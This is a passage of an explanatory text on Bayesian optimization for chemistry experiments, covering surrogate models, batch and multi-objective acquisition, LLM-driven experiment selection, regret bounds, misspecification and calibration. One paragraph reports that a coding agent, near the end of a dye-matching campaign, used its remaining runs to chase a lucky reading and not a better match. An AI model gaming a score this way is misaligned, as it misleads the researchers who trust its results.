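These scores all account for only the next experiment. Frazier reports that in the few special problems where researchers could calculate the best long-range plan, one-step rules performed nearly as well, within 2% in one set of tests. For ordinary problems, researchers have to approximate the plan, and the resulting errors often outweigh the benefit of planning ahead.

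### Other surrogates, and choices without a scale

Fitting a Gaussian process requires inverting a matrix with one row for every result, so the computing time grows with the cube of the number of results. This is an obstacle with 50,000 experiments but not with 50. The main alternatives are random forests and neural networks.

A *random forest* averages the predictions of a hundred or more decision trees, each fitted to a different random resample of the results. The spread of these predictions serves as the standard deviation. Forests handle sudden jumps in yield well and need little tuning. Far from the data, however, the trees tend to repeat the results at the edge of the range, so the spread may be small even though no evidence supports the prediction.

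A *Bayesian neural network* gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. Each draw of the weights gives a different prediction, and the spread of the predictions represents the model's uncertainty. The exact calculation is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers approximate it, often by training several networks from different random starts and comparing their predictions. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) worked with seven tables of completed experiments. Their statistical baseline used a neural network for the two protein tables, which hold about 150,000 variants each, and Gaussian processes for the five smaller tables.

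Solvents and catalysts have no natural scale. The simplest way to encode them, called *one-hot*, gives each one its own on-off column. Any two solvents are then equally far apart, so a good result in DMF raises the prediction for toluene as much as for DMAc, a close chemical relative of DMF. Describing each solvent by properties such as polarity and molecular size instead places similar solvents near each other.

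*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compared the two codes on six tables of completed reactions. Molecular descriptors clearly helped in one table, where each option bundled a coupling reagent, a base and an additive, probably because they split the bundle into its parts. They made the search worse in two tables and changed little in the rest. Descriptors help if they capture what governs the yield, but the chemist is often still trying to find out what that is.

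### Batches and several objectives

Laboratories can often run several experiments at once. Filling a batch with the designs with the highest individual scores works badly, because these designs tend to be near-copies of one another. Suppose a third candidate differs from Y by half a degree, so the model expects almost the same yield from both. Its expected improvement is also about 3.07, higher than X's, but it would add almost nothing to a batch that already includes Y.

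Frazier defines expected improvement for a whole batch as the average amount by which the batch's best member beats the best yield so far. Y and its near-copy together score about 3.1, while Y and X score about 4.5 if the model treats their yields as unrelated. There is no convenient formula for larger batches. *A Modular Agentic Framework for Synthetically Constrained Multi-Objective Hit-to-Lead Optimization* (2026), on software for drug chemistry, estimates the average by drawing many possible sets of results from the Gaussian process.

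A quicker way is to fill the batch one design at a time. The program picks a design, assumes its result will match the prediction, refits the model and picks the next. Refitting shrinks the uncertainty around the first design, so the program picks the next one elsewhere. Desautels, Krause and Burdick (2012), in *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, do much the same with the upper confidence bound. They can update the variance before any results arrive because its formula does not use them. *Thompson sampling* gets variety by chance. For each place in the batch, it draws one random curve from the Gaussian process and runs the design where that curve peaks.

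Chemists also tend to have more than one goal, such as high yield and high selectivity. They can combine the goals in a weighted sum or rank them by priority. MacKnight and colleagues ranked them for a reaction with an unwanted by-product. Their program kept the candidates whose predicted yield was high enough, then looked among these for the least by-product.

A chemist who would rather not fix a trade-off in advance can look for the *Pareto front*, the set of designs that no other design beats on every objective. Suppose design A gives a yield of 80 and a selectivity of 70, and B gives 70 and 90. Neither beats the other on both, so both are on the front. The program plots yield against selectivity and measures the area that the front covers above a chosen minimum on each axis. With both minimums set at 50, A and B together cover an area of 1,000. A new design at 75 and 85 would add 75.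 The acquisition function scores each candidate by the area it is expected to add.

When a good enough result will do, experimenters can look for the design that can drift furthest from its intended settings while its result stays above a set threshold, as Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues (2026) do in *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization*. In their example, professionals develop a cake recipe with exact measurements, and home cooks then bake it in unreliable ovens. The most robust recipe may be very different from the one that tastes best in the test kitchen.

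### Language models that choose the experiments

A language model can choose the experiments itself, without a surrogate model or an acquisition function. In the procedure of MacKnight and colleagues, the opening prompt lists the settings, the allowed values, the objective and the number of experiments to propose each round. In every later round, the model receives the full history of designs and results and has to describe the trends, state a hypothesis, give its reasons and name the next experiments. Without a surrogate model, the program has no standard deviation to check. It also cannot reliably stop the model from repeating an experiment or naming an option that is not on the list. An impossible proposal used up a run from the budget.

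A language model may be able to use knowledge from its training to predict which ligands will work in a reaction before anyone has run an experiment, while a Gaussian process normally has to start with random runs. Akke and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. One prompt gave the full chemistry. Another replaced the names of the components with labels such as "ligand_1" but in most cases kept their chemical properties. A third turned the problem into a puzzle about cars, trees and animals with the same hidden results.

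The models did about equally well with and without the names, which suggests that they worked mostly from the chemical properties, not from remembered results. Compared with the puzzle version, the chemistry gave them an average advantage of about one batch of experiments, but the uncertainty range included no benefit. The chemistry could also mislead them, as when GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided the best ligand.

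Akke and colleagues also examined how the models responded to results, estimating each model's beliefs from its written reasoning and the experiments it picked. A sound reasoner's beliefs should not change in a predictable direction, because a chemist who can foresee that the next result will raise an estimate should already have raised it. The models' beliefs changed in a predictable way that indicates overreaction to new data.

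The models also explored too little. Their reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, but the designs they picked stayed close to those already in the prompt, and explicitly instructing them to explore made no difference. Giving them a statistical tool that supplied predictions and uncertainties moved their choices about halfway towards those of statistical methods that prioritize uncertain designs. When the history was also removed from the prompt, so that the data reached the models only through the tool, they explored about as much as Thompson sampling does. The effect on final yields was too variable to measure, and no arrangement beat the best statistical method on average.

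Unlike Akke and colleagues, MacKnight and colleagues found that language models spread their choices more widely than Bayesian optimization does. The two teams used different models and measures. MacKnight and colleagues measured how evenly a campaign uses the available solvents, bases and so on, while Akke and colleagues counted how many settings differ between a new design and earlier ones. Both findings may be right, because a campaign that changes one setting at a time can try every solvent and every base without moving far from its earlier designs.

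It is also unclear how much the language models use the results. *La Agente Óptima* cites a 2025 experiment in which Gupta and colleagues shuffled the results among the designs and the language model did no worse, which suggests that it chose from prior knowledge alone. Another possible explanation, from Akke and colleagues, is that the models stay near the designs in the prompt whatever the results, and shuffling leaves those designs unchanged.

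An agent that can write code can get around these weaknesses by fitting its own model to the data. Qin and colleagues gave the dye problem to Claude Opus 5 with a Python sandbox and no internet access. The prompt called the volumes x and the absorbances y to keep the agent from using what it knew about color. For each target, the agent first tried an equal mixture of the four liquids and then each liquid alone. It then fit straight lines and curves that level off, switched between them as results came in, and checked whether the instrument was drifting. It never used the standard Bayesian optimization software available to it.

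The agent matched all three targets in fewer runs than the Bayesian optimizer. This may be partly because it tried simple curves with few parameters, which suit the way absorbance rises with the amount of dye. The optimizer's Gaussian process had to learn that shape from the data, starting with 12 random runs that may have been less informative than the agent's five planned ones. Each method ran only one campaign per target, so chance could have had a large effect on the comparison.

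The agent's behavior at the end of these campaigns is a reason for caution. Once it decided that only noise separated its mixtures from the target, it used most of its remaining runs on near-identical mixtures. In the campaign for the third target, it ran simulations to find the best way to get a lucky reading. A best score obtained that way is weak evidence of how well the mixture matches the target.

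Other systems leave the choice of each experiment to Bayesian optimization and use the language model for the work around it. In *Agentic-MatriBO* (Zeng, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the language model proposes a surrogate, acquisition function and search strategy. Fixed code checks the proposal against a catalog of permitted components and validates the candidate experiments. In *La Agente Óptima*, an agent writes a program that runs the optimization loop with constant settings, and the language model is used only when something needs interpreting. The system can record the acquisition function, prediction and uncertainty behind each suggestion, so a chemist can look up why it suggested an experiment.

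In one campaign, that system searched for a liquid mixture whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65 ± 1 degrees. The agent detected and corrected a measurement failure partway through, and the angle eventually fell to 67.8 degrees. The agent then concluded that the available reagents probably could not reach the target and recommended changing the formulation.

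## What theory guarantees, and what a wrong model breaks

Researchers calculate information gain, expected improvement and the upper confidence bound from the model's probabilities. If those probabilities are right, several theorems guarantee that experimenting is worthwhile. If the model is wrong, these guarantees no longer hold, and the experiments the loop picks may not reveal the error.

### Free information

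In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a rational decision-maker should never turn down free information. He wanted to explain why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

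Suppose the chemist must decide whether to use the old bottle of catalyst in a production run. The catalyst is equally likely to be active or spoiled. Using it would earn 100 if it is active and lose 140 if it is spoiled, while throwing it away earns nothing. Without a test, the chemist throws it away, because using it would lose 20 on average. After a positive result from test B, the catalyst is 80% likely to be active, so using it earns 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 140 = 52 on average, and the chemist uses it. After a negative result, the chemist throws it away. Positive results come up half the time, so the test raises expected earnings from 0 to 26.

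The proof generalizes this. Without the test, the chemist must choose one action for all possible results. With the test, the chemist can choose the best action for each result, which may be the same action every time. So the test can't lower the average, and it leaves the average unchanged only if a single action is best after every result. If a spoiled catalyst would lose 500, the chemist would throw the bottle away even after a positive result, so test B would be worthless for this decision even though it would still be informative.

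Good's theorem applies to someone who holds exact probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, such as a chemist who says only that the chance of an active catalyst is between 30% and 70%.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem averages over the decision-maker's own probabilities. Suppose a supplier has swapped the labels on the test, so that "positive" really means spoiled. The chemist still expects to earn 26. But after a "positive" result the catalyst has only a 20% chance of being active, and using it loses 92 on average. Half of all results are "positive", so the free test lowers the true average from 0 to −46. The theorem still holds, because it applies only to the average the chemist expects.

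### A limit on regret

Srinivas and colleagues proved a guarantee for the search for the best result. The *regret* of an experiment is how far its true yield falls short of the best possible yield. If the average regret over a campaign is 5 points, at least one design in it must be within 5 points of the best. For a finite list of designs, the theorem says that with probability 1 − *δ*,

- total regret after *T* runs ≤ √(*C* × *T* × *β* × *γ*)

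Here *β* is the square of the multiplier in the upper confidence bound, *γ* is the most information that any *T* experiments could give about the curve, and *C* depends only on the noise. For common kernels *γ* grows slowly, because after a while each new run adds little information. Total regret therefore grows more slowly than the number of runs, so the average regret per run shrinks toward zero.

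The guarantee is weak for small budgets. With the chemist's eight designs and *δ* set at 10%, the theorem requires a multiplier that starts at 3.1 and reaches 4.7 by the twentieth run, well above the 1 or 2 in the earlier examples. Over 20 runs, the formula limits the average regret to about 110 points of yield, which rules out nothing because regret can't exceed 100 points. After 10,000 runs the limit is about 12 points. A real search would normally do much better than these limits.

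The guarantee also weakens as the number of settings grows. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness 2.5, a common choice, Srinivas and colleagues' bound on the average regret shrinks roughly as 1/*T*^0.36 with one setting and as 1/*T*^0.05 with six. Halving the bound takes about 7 times as many runs with one setting and several hundred thousand times as many with six.

The theorem also assumes that the true curve is a random draw from the chemist's Gaussian process, with the same kernel, length scale and noise. Srinivas and colleagues have a second version for a fixed, unknown curve, which needs an upper limit on the curve's *norm*, a measure of how much the curve bends relative to the kernel. With the 20 °C length scale and the prior of 40% plus or minus 20 points, a curve that gives 60% at both 80 and 90 °C has a norm of at least 1.03, while one that drops from 60% to 20% between those temperatures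 has a norm of at least 4.1.

A curve with a finite norm can closely match almost any continuous curve, so the size of the limit on the norm is what matters. The chemist has to supply this limit before the first run because it helps set the multiplier. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (2017) proves a better bound using narrower confidence intervals, but it still assumes a limit on the norm.

Results can show that the chemist's limit is too low. For example, yields of 60% and 20% at neighboring temperatures would rule out a limit of 3. But no set of results can show that the limit is high enough, because the true curve could have a narrow spike between two tested temperatures.

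### A forecaster must expect to be calibrated

A chemist cannot count on a wrong model to lower its own confidence eventually, as Dawid showed in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). He proved that a forecaster must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run if its probabilities are *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, and if it learns each outcome before making the next forecast.

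A rule for selecting forecasts to check may use only what the forecaster knew beforehand. For example, it might select every day on which the forecast chance of rain was close to 30%. For any such rule that never stops selecting days, the forecaster must give probability 1 to the proportion of rainy days among those selected converging to the average forecast for those days.

In the proof, the expected error of each forecast is zero, given what the forecaster knows at the time. Dawid divides the first checked error by 1, the second by 2, and so on, and adds the results. The variance of this sum cannot exceed π²/24, about 0.41, so the sum converges, which implies that the average error goes to zero.

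Suppose a Gaussian process has given a hundred 90% intervals, one run at a time, and only 60 have contained the result. The model assigns a record that bad a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵. Feeding all the results back into the model will change its predictions and perhaps its length scale, but it will still assign the next 90% interval a 90% chance of containing the result.

Dawid thought this was a serious problem for the theory of rational belief, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated and sensible ones know it. Correcting forecasts for a bad record makes them incoherent. Dawid wondered whether a forecaster could hold beliefs that account for that record and remain coherent, and Oakes (1985) proved that this is impossible.

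Dawid points out that the problem is harmless with software, because people use a statistical system tentatively and change or discard it when its predictions don't match what happens. He suggests choosing in advance an event to which the model assigns a probability near zero, and treating its occurrence as evidence against the model. The statistician Joseph Kadane objected in a published comment that Dawid was vague about how much evidence should count, since no finite record can contradict a claim about the infinite long run. In practice the chemist has to pick a threshold, and 60 out of 100 would fail any reasonable one.

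The theorem requires feedback after every forecast, which a chemist who runs a whole batch at once doesn't get. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if the events are independent. Predictions for neighboring designs tend to be wrong together, so 40 misses in a single batch are weaker evidence against a model than 40 misses spread over separate runs.

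A wrong model can also pass the calibration check. Dawid gives the example of a model that treats a series of successes and failures as independent trials. Its forecast settles at the overall success rate, so it looks calibrated even if successes come in streaks. Checking only the trials that follow a success would expose the error. The result therefore depends on which forecasts the chemist checks, and a loop that chooses its own experiments may never run the ones that would expose a wrong model.

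### A straight line through a curve

Suppose the true result of an experiment is *y* = *x*², where the setting *x* runs from −1 to 1. The chemist's model is a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bx*, and the chemist correctly sets the measurement noise at 0.1. After *n* runs placed evenly on both sides of zero, the standard deviation of the line's height at *x* is

- *s*(*x*) = 0.1 × √(1/*n* + *x*²/*S*), where *S* is the sum of the squared settings already run

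This is largest at the ends, so a loop that picks the most informative experiment alternates between −1 and 1. It continues this pattern whatever the results are, because they do not affect these standard deviations.

Every reading is 1, give or take 0.1, so the fitted line is flat at a height of 1, and the readings scatter around it as much as the chemist expected. The model's 90% intervals for these readings would be right 90% of the time. After 100 runs, the model's standard deviation for the height of the curve at *x* = 0 is 0.1/√100 = 0.01. The true height there is 0, so the prediction is wrong by 1, or 100 standard deviations. The model's 90% interval for the height contains the true value on only about 1% of the range, next to the ends. Another 9,900 runs would cut the standard deviation to 0.001 but leave the error at 1.

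The table compares three ways of spending 100 runs.

| Where the runs go | Height of fitted line | Mean squared error over the range | Scatter of readings around the line | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the two ends | 1.00 | 0.533 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Half at the ends, half spread evenly | 0.67 | 0.200 | 0.41 | 0.012 |
| All spread evenly | 0.33 | 0.089 | 0.31 | 0.017 |

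Spreading the runs evenly reduces the error to a sixth. It also reveals that the straight-line model is wrong, because the readings scatter three times as widely as noise alone would explain. But if the true relationship had been a straight line, the chemist would have needed three times as many evenly spread runs to measure the slope as precisely as with runs at the ends.

The line is misspecified, and the loop's choices also cause *covariate shift*, a difference between the settings that supplied the data and the settings where the chemist needs predictions. Covariate shift does much less harm when the model is right. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) shows this with the same curve. A model of the form *y* = *βx*² fitted to data from only part of the range still predicts the rest well,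 while a model of the form *y* = *βx* predicts it badly.

### Where the error comes from

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) splits the mean squared error of a fitted model into three terms. The calculation uses three curves. In the example, the truth is *x*², the best curve the model could produce is a flat line at 1/3, and the curve it did produce from the data is a flat line at 1.

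- **Misspecification bias** is the average squared gap between the best possible line and the truth. It is 0.089, and no choice of data can reduce it.
- **Estimation bias** is the average squared gap between the fitted line and the best possible one. It is (2/3)² = 0.444, and it comes from where the loop placed its runs.
- **Error amplification** is twice the average product of the two gaps, with their signs. It is 0 here, because the best possible line is too high in the middle of the range by as much, on average, as it is too low near the ends.

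The terms add up to 0.533. The third term is always zero for linear regression, but it can matter in other models. Suppose the true yield at some setting is 50, the best version of the model predicts 54, and the fitted model predicts 63. The gaps are 4 and 9. Their squares, 16 and 81, and twice their product, 72, add up to 169, the square of the total error of 13. If the fitted model had predicted 45 instead, the squares would be the same, but the third term would be −72 and the total would be 25. The two errors partly cancel because they have opposite signs. Tang and colleagues call this *de-amplification*.

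They also prove an upper limit on the total error. Its main factor, which multiplies the misspecification error, is the largest ratio across the range of how often predictions are needed at a setting to how often the loop ran it. If all the runs are at the two ends, the ratio is infinite in the middle and the limit is useless. If half the runs are spread evenly, the ratio is at most 2.

### Simulated experiments with a wrong model

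Sloman and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 runs each, in which the true relationship was a quadratic curve. With a quadratic or cubic model, designs chosen for information led to accurate predictions faster than random designs did, though both were equally accurate in the end. With a straight-line model, the chosen designs ended up giving worse predictions than the random ones, and the gap was larger when the true curve was further from any straight line.

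The same thing happened in a simulated psychology study, where the program chose which of 200 gambles to offer a participant. The model assumed that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, as expected utility theory requires. When the simulated participants did so, choosing gambles for information sped up learning. When they followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better, choosing gambles for information led to systematically worse predictions than choosing them at random. Sloman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of a trait such as risk-seeking could lead to poor decisions about individuals, including treatment recommendations. The researchers chose how the model was wrong in these simulations, so the results show that the harm can happen but not how common it is.

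When Sloman and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the assumed noise tenfold, above its true level, the penalty disappeared and the chosen designs did about as well as random ones. They then repeated the simulation with the designs chosen under the original noise setting, and the improvement was nearly the same. It therefore came almost entirely from wider predictions rather than better experiments.

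Assuming more noise helps less than it seems to. Sloman and colleagues scored predictions by the probability they gave to the actual results, and a wide prediction loses less on this score when it is wrong. In the *x*² example, assuming a noise of 1 instead of 0.1 would still leave a flat line at a height of 1 and a mean squared error of 0.533. The predictions would be less overconfident but no more accurate. If the model is right, assuming more noise also weakens every conclusion the chemist can draw.

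### Sampling where predictions are needed

The most direct remedy for covariate shift is to take some of the data from the settings where the chemist needs predictions. Tang and colleagues build this into the acquisition function by multiplying each design's expected information gain by a factor that is larger if running the design would make the whole set of runs more like the target range. To find de-amplifying designs without knowing the truth, they add a second factor that favors settings where the current fit disagrees with a rival fit, trained to match the data while staying different from the current one.

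When the true relationship was quadratic but the model was a straight line, the full method, R-IDeA, predicted better than designs chosen at random, for information alone, or with only the first factor. It also did best in two other tests, locating the source of a signal and choosing when to take blood samples after a drug dose. Its designs in both tests were the least representative of any method's, so covering the target range can't be the only thing that matters.

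Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, also tested R-IDeA on a drug-dosing problem, where its error was so much larger than the other methods' that they left it off the plot. Their paper shares two authors with the R-IDeA paper. They made the model wrong by adding outliers or changing the noise, and they measured error differently from the R-IDeA paper. The method may help with some kinds of wrong model and fail with others.

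Representative sampling also has drawbacks. The chemist must know in advance where predictions will be needed, and R-IDeA has tuning parameters that interact. If the model is right, some runs go to less informative places.

### Trusting each result less

Other remedies keep the model but give each result less weight. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) derives such a rule from a game. The experimenter chooses a design, and an imaginary opponent then changes how the data arise, within a fixed limit, to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The experimenter looks for the design that is most informative in its worst case, hence the name *maximin*.

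The solution replaces Bayes' rule with a cautious version:

- posterior ∝ prior × (probability of the result)^*α*

where *α* lies between 0 and 1. With the ordinary value of 1, every result counts in full. With Gaussian noise and *α* = 0.25, 100 results count as much as 25 would.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the rule on 10,000 simulated experiments in which the real noise produced more extreme readings than the model allowed. The ordinary posterior was badly overconfident, and lowering *α* improved its calibration. In a linear regression with the best choice of designs, the error in the estimates hardly changed, from 0.257 with the ordinary rule to 0.247 with the most cautious one. In a simulated comparison of two versions of a product, the error fell by a third, from 0.106 to 0.071.

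Barlas and colleagues go further and replace the probability of the result with a loss function, which penalizes disagreement between prediction and reading and can give little weight to readings far from what the model expects. This is called *generalized Bayesian updating*. They use the same loss function to choose the designs. In one example with two hidden signal sources and some corrupted readings, the generalized loop found both sources and the ordinary loop did not.

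When the model is right, the method can do worse than ordinary updating. It did so in the drug-dosing problem, which allowed only five runs, because it learned more slowly. The chemist also has to choose a learning rate, which sets how strongly each result counts, before there are any data to base it on. With one loss function and a low learning rate, predictions in the drug-dosing problem got worse as more data arrived. The value of *α* in the maximin method is also a matter of judgment.

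Neither remedy would rescue the chemist with the straight line. For a line with Gaussian noise, the maximin score of a design works out at

- ½ log₂(1 + *α* × *s*²/0.1²)

This rises with *s* whatever the value of *α*, so all the runs still go to the ends. In a linear regression test by Barlas and colleagues, most methods also ran experiments at the extremes and did about equally well. Discounting outliers doesn't help either, because every reading at the ends agrees with the line. To get a standard deviation of 0.5 at *x* = 0, which would make an error of 1 unsurprising, the chemist would have to set *α* to 0.0004, so that a hundred measurements counted as a twenty-fifth of one.

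### Experiments that test the model

A chemist can also run experiments meant to show that the model is wrong. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) proposes two scores for choosing them. The *expected discriminatory information* measures how well an experiment could tell the model apart from an alternative. The *expected generalized information gain* measures how much the chemist would really learn by updating the wrong model if the alternative were true. It can be negative, meaning the experiment would leave the chemist worse informed.

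In the *x*² example, the natural alternative to a line is a curve with one bend. Any parabola that passes through 1 at both ends differs most from the flat line at the center, so the test should go there. The line predicts 1 ± 0.1 and the reading is near 0, so one run is enough to show that the line is wrong.

After 100 runs at the ends, testing the line with a run at the center sacrifices very little information. Even if the line were right, that run would provide 0.007 bits, compared with 0.014 for another run at an end. Sloman and colleagues also recommend adding some exploratory runs to an adaptive campaign. Based on this calculation, a few of them should sacrifice very little information once the model's parameters are well known.

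The weakness is that somebody has to think of the alternative. After the failed test, the chemist would probably switch to a quadratic model, for which the most informative places to measure are the two ends and the center. If the truth were 1 + sin(π*x), the chemist would measure 1 at all three places, and both the line and the quadratic would fit perfectly. Catanach and Das suggest using a set of plausible alternatives, or measuring how sensitive the score is to small changes in the model, but both depend on the chemist's idea of what could be wrong.

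A Gaussian process can fit many more shapes, and it is least certain far from its data, so using one would soon lead to a run in the middle of the range. Sloman and colleagues recommend using flexible models like this alongside simpler ones. But a Gaussian process has no parameter, such as a slope, that a scientist can interpret directly, and it requires an assumption about smoothness.

### Safe exploration

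The smoothness assumption matters most when some designs are dangerous. *Safe exploration* methods start from designs known to be safe and run a new one only if the model's confidence interval lies entirely on the safe side of a threshold. Each result shrinks the intervals around it, so the region the model considers safe grows outward. With high probability, the loop never runs an unsafe experiment, provided the curve's bending or steepness stays within an assumed limit. The regret bound depends on the same kind of limit, and here too the results can't confirm it.

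Suppose a reactor can withstand 10 bar, and the chemist has measured 3 bar at 60 °C and 4 bar at 70 °C. The pressure has risen by 0.1 bar per degree, so the chemist assumes it will rise by at most twice that, 0.2 bar per degree. The pressure at 100 °C would then be at most 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 bar, so the method allows a run there. But above 85 °C the mixture decomposes and gives off gas, and the pressure rises by 1 bar per degree. At 100 °C it would reach 20.5 bar, even though both earlier measurements were consistent with the chemist's assumption.

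If the chemist had allowed for 1 bar per degree, the next run could have been no hotter than 76 °C, and the ones after that no hotter than about 81 and 86 °C. The loop would have approached the limit in small steps without crossing it. If the mixture did not decompose, the same caution would have used extra runs. The chemist has to choose between the two assumptions before seeing any data from above 70 °C, and knowledge of the chemistry is the best guide.

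## Calibration and overconfidence in the models that choose

A safe-exploration method checks the model's interval for a design before running it, so an interval that is too narrow can cause an accident. In ordinary Bayesian optimization, the damage is less visible because the loop passes over good designs. The chemist can compare the intervals with results only for designs that the loop has already run.

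### Measuring calibration

The simplest measure of calibration is *coverage*. The chemist takes predictions the model made before seeing the results and counts how many results fell inside the 90% intervals. For a bell curve, the 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations. If the model's standard deviations are half what they should be, the 90% intervals will contain only about 59% of the results, and the 50% intervals about 26%.

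Foldager and colleagues check 20 levels at once. For each level *p*, they take the value that a result should fall below with probability *p*, according to the model, and count how often results really do:

- calibration error = average over *p* of (share of results below that value − *p*)²

A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration error of 0 if the data are unlimited. With 20 results, it has a 13% chance of capturing 16 or fewer in its 90% intervals, which makes it look overconfident. A model whose 90% intervals cover only 80% of results has a 21% chance of capturing 18 or more, which makes it look well calibrated. Foldager and colleagues show that measuring coverage ten times as precisely takes a hundred times as many results, and few laboratories can collect that many. They warn that a correction fitted to a handful of results may make a good model's calibration worse.

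Some models choose among categories and attach a probability to the choice, so they give no interval to check. The usual measure for them is the *expected calibration error*. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, sort the predictions into ten groups by stated confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each group:

- ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |share correct − average confidence|

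Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 45 right, and 40 predictions at 60% confidence and gets 26 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

These measures average over all the predictions they are computed from, but a loop favors the designs that look most promising. Suppose the chemist has 1,000 possible designs, and the model's 90% intervals cover 92% of results for 950 ordinary designs but only 52% for the 50 most promising ones. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, so the model passes the calibration check, yet the loop then runs all its experiments on the 50 designs where the intervals are least reliable.

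*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that design aircraft wings. A learned predictor estimates a wing's ratio of lift to drag in about a second, while a fluid-dynamics simulation takes about 30 processor-core hours and can fail without giving a score. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which wings would fail, and scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a random failing wing as riskier than a random successful one, where 0.5 is guessing. The scores were 0.65 to 0.71 on held-out wings from the original collection and 0.41 to 0.75 on wings that optimizers proposed. Some classifiers therefore did worse than guessing on the wings the search needed them to judge.

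The lift-to-drag predictor had the same weakness. It had learned only from simulations that finished, and it often gave high scores to wings whose simulations then failed. At the lowest of three lift settings, one method simulated the 32 designs that the predictor scored highest and found no valid wing in any of ten attempts. A method that used each simulation result to generate new designs found a valid wing in all ten.

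### Why the standard deviations come out too small

A Gaussian process needs a length scale, and with few results the software can only estimate it roughly. After the two DMF runs, length scales of 20 and 40 °C fit about equally well but predict 69 ± 8 and 75 ± 5 for a run at 100 °C. Software that picks 40 °C because it fits slightly better will report 75 ± 5, treating the length scale as known. Weighting both length scales equally gives a prediction of 72 with a standard deviation of 7. The extra uncertainty comes from not knowing the length scale, and most programs leave it out.

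Misjudging the noise has the same effect. Suppose the chemist sets the model's noise to a standard deviation of about 3 points, but the reagent varies between deliveries and the true value is 8. After the first reading at 70 °C, the model's 90% interval for a repeat run extends about 7 points either side of its prediction, but a real repeat would land inside it less than half the time. Foldager and colleagues suggest spending some of the budget on measuring the noise, but this takes many runs. With a true standard deviation of 8, an estimate from five repeats would fall between about 3.4 and 12.3 nine times out of ten.

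Extrapolation is a third cause of overconfidence. Far from its data, a Gaussian process returns to the prior, here 40 plus or minus 20, so its uncertainty there is only as accurate as the chemist's first guess. If the length scale is too long, the model returns to the prior too slowly, and its uncertainty will be too small at points well away from the data. When an experiment has many settings, nearly every new design is an extrapolation. Yang and colleagues describe a wing by 38 numbers, each with a fixed range. Data that filled the inner 90% of every range would cover only 0.9³⁸ of the space, or about 2%.

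Neural networks have no prior mean to return to. Their standard deviation is usually the spread of several predictions, from separately trained networks or from one network with random parts switched off each time. Because these predictions share training data and architecture, they can agree closely on a wrong answer. *Graph-Based Bayesian Optimization for Quantum Circuit Architecture Search with Uncertainty Calibrated Surrogates* (2025) uses the second method, with 30 predictions per circuit. It offers an optional correction that replaces each standard deviation *σ* with *aσ* + *b*, where *a* and *b* come from a small set of held-out results.

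Training a model on designs it chose itself makes its calibration worse. Foldager and colleagues trained each kind of model on 100 random designs, and again on 10 random designs plus 90 that the model had picked by expected improvement, then tested it on 1,000 random designs. The table gives the square root of the models' calibration error, which is roughly the typical gap between stated and observed frequency.

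| Surrogate | Gap after 100 random runs (points) | Gap after 10 random and 90 chosen runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 5 | 13 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 6 | 15 |
| Random forest | 7 | 20 |
| Bayesian neural network | 30 | 34 |

The test designs covered the whole range, including parts the loop had good reason to skip, so the second column overstates the harm to the search. All four kinds of model were overconfident to some degree, since each was best calibrated when the researchers multiplied its standard deviations by a number above 1.

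### The design that the loop never runs

In the earlier example, with 80% as the best yield so far, expected improvement favored design Y (predicted 78, standard deviation 10) over design X (82 and 2). Now suppose that 10 is the right standard deviation for Y but the model reports 3. Then *Z* = −2/3, and

- EI = −2 × 0.253 + 3 × 0.319 = 0.45

The chemist runs X. Y actually had a 12% chance of reaching 90%, but the model now puts that chance at about 3 in 100,000. A smaller error would have led to the same choice, since X ranks above Y whenever the reported figure for Y is below about 7.7.

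Later runs will not expose the error. If X gives 82% as predicted, the best result so far rises and Y's score drops to 0.13. The loop will keep trying designs near X as long as any of them scores higher than that, and none of those runs will provide information about Y. Too much uncertainty, by contrast, corrects itself. If the model had reported an uncertainty of 20 for Y, the chemist would have run Y, perhaps wasting a run, and the result would have reduced the uncertainty.

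*Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation Improves Bayesian Optimization* (Deshpande and Kuleshov, 2021) gives an example of how overconfidence can mislead a search. The aim was to find the lowest point on a standard test curve with one setting and two valleys. The search began with three points, none of them in the deeper valley. The Gaussian process was overconfident about the gap between these points, so the search never sampled there and settled permanently in the shallower valley.

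### The optimizer's curse

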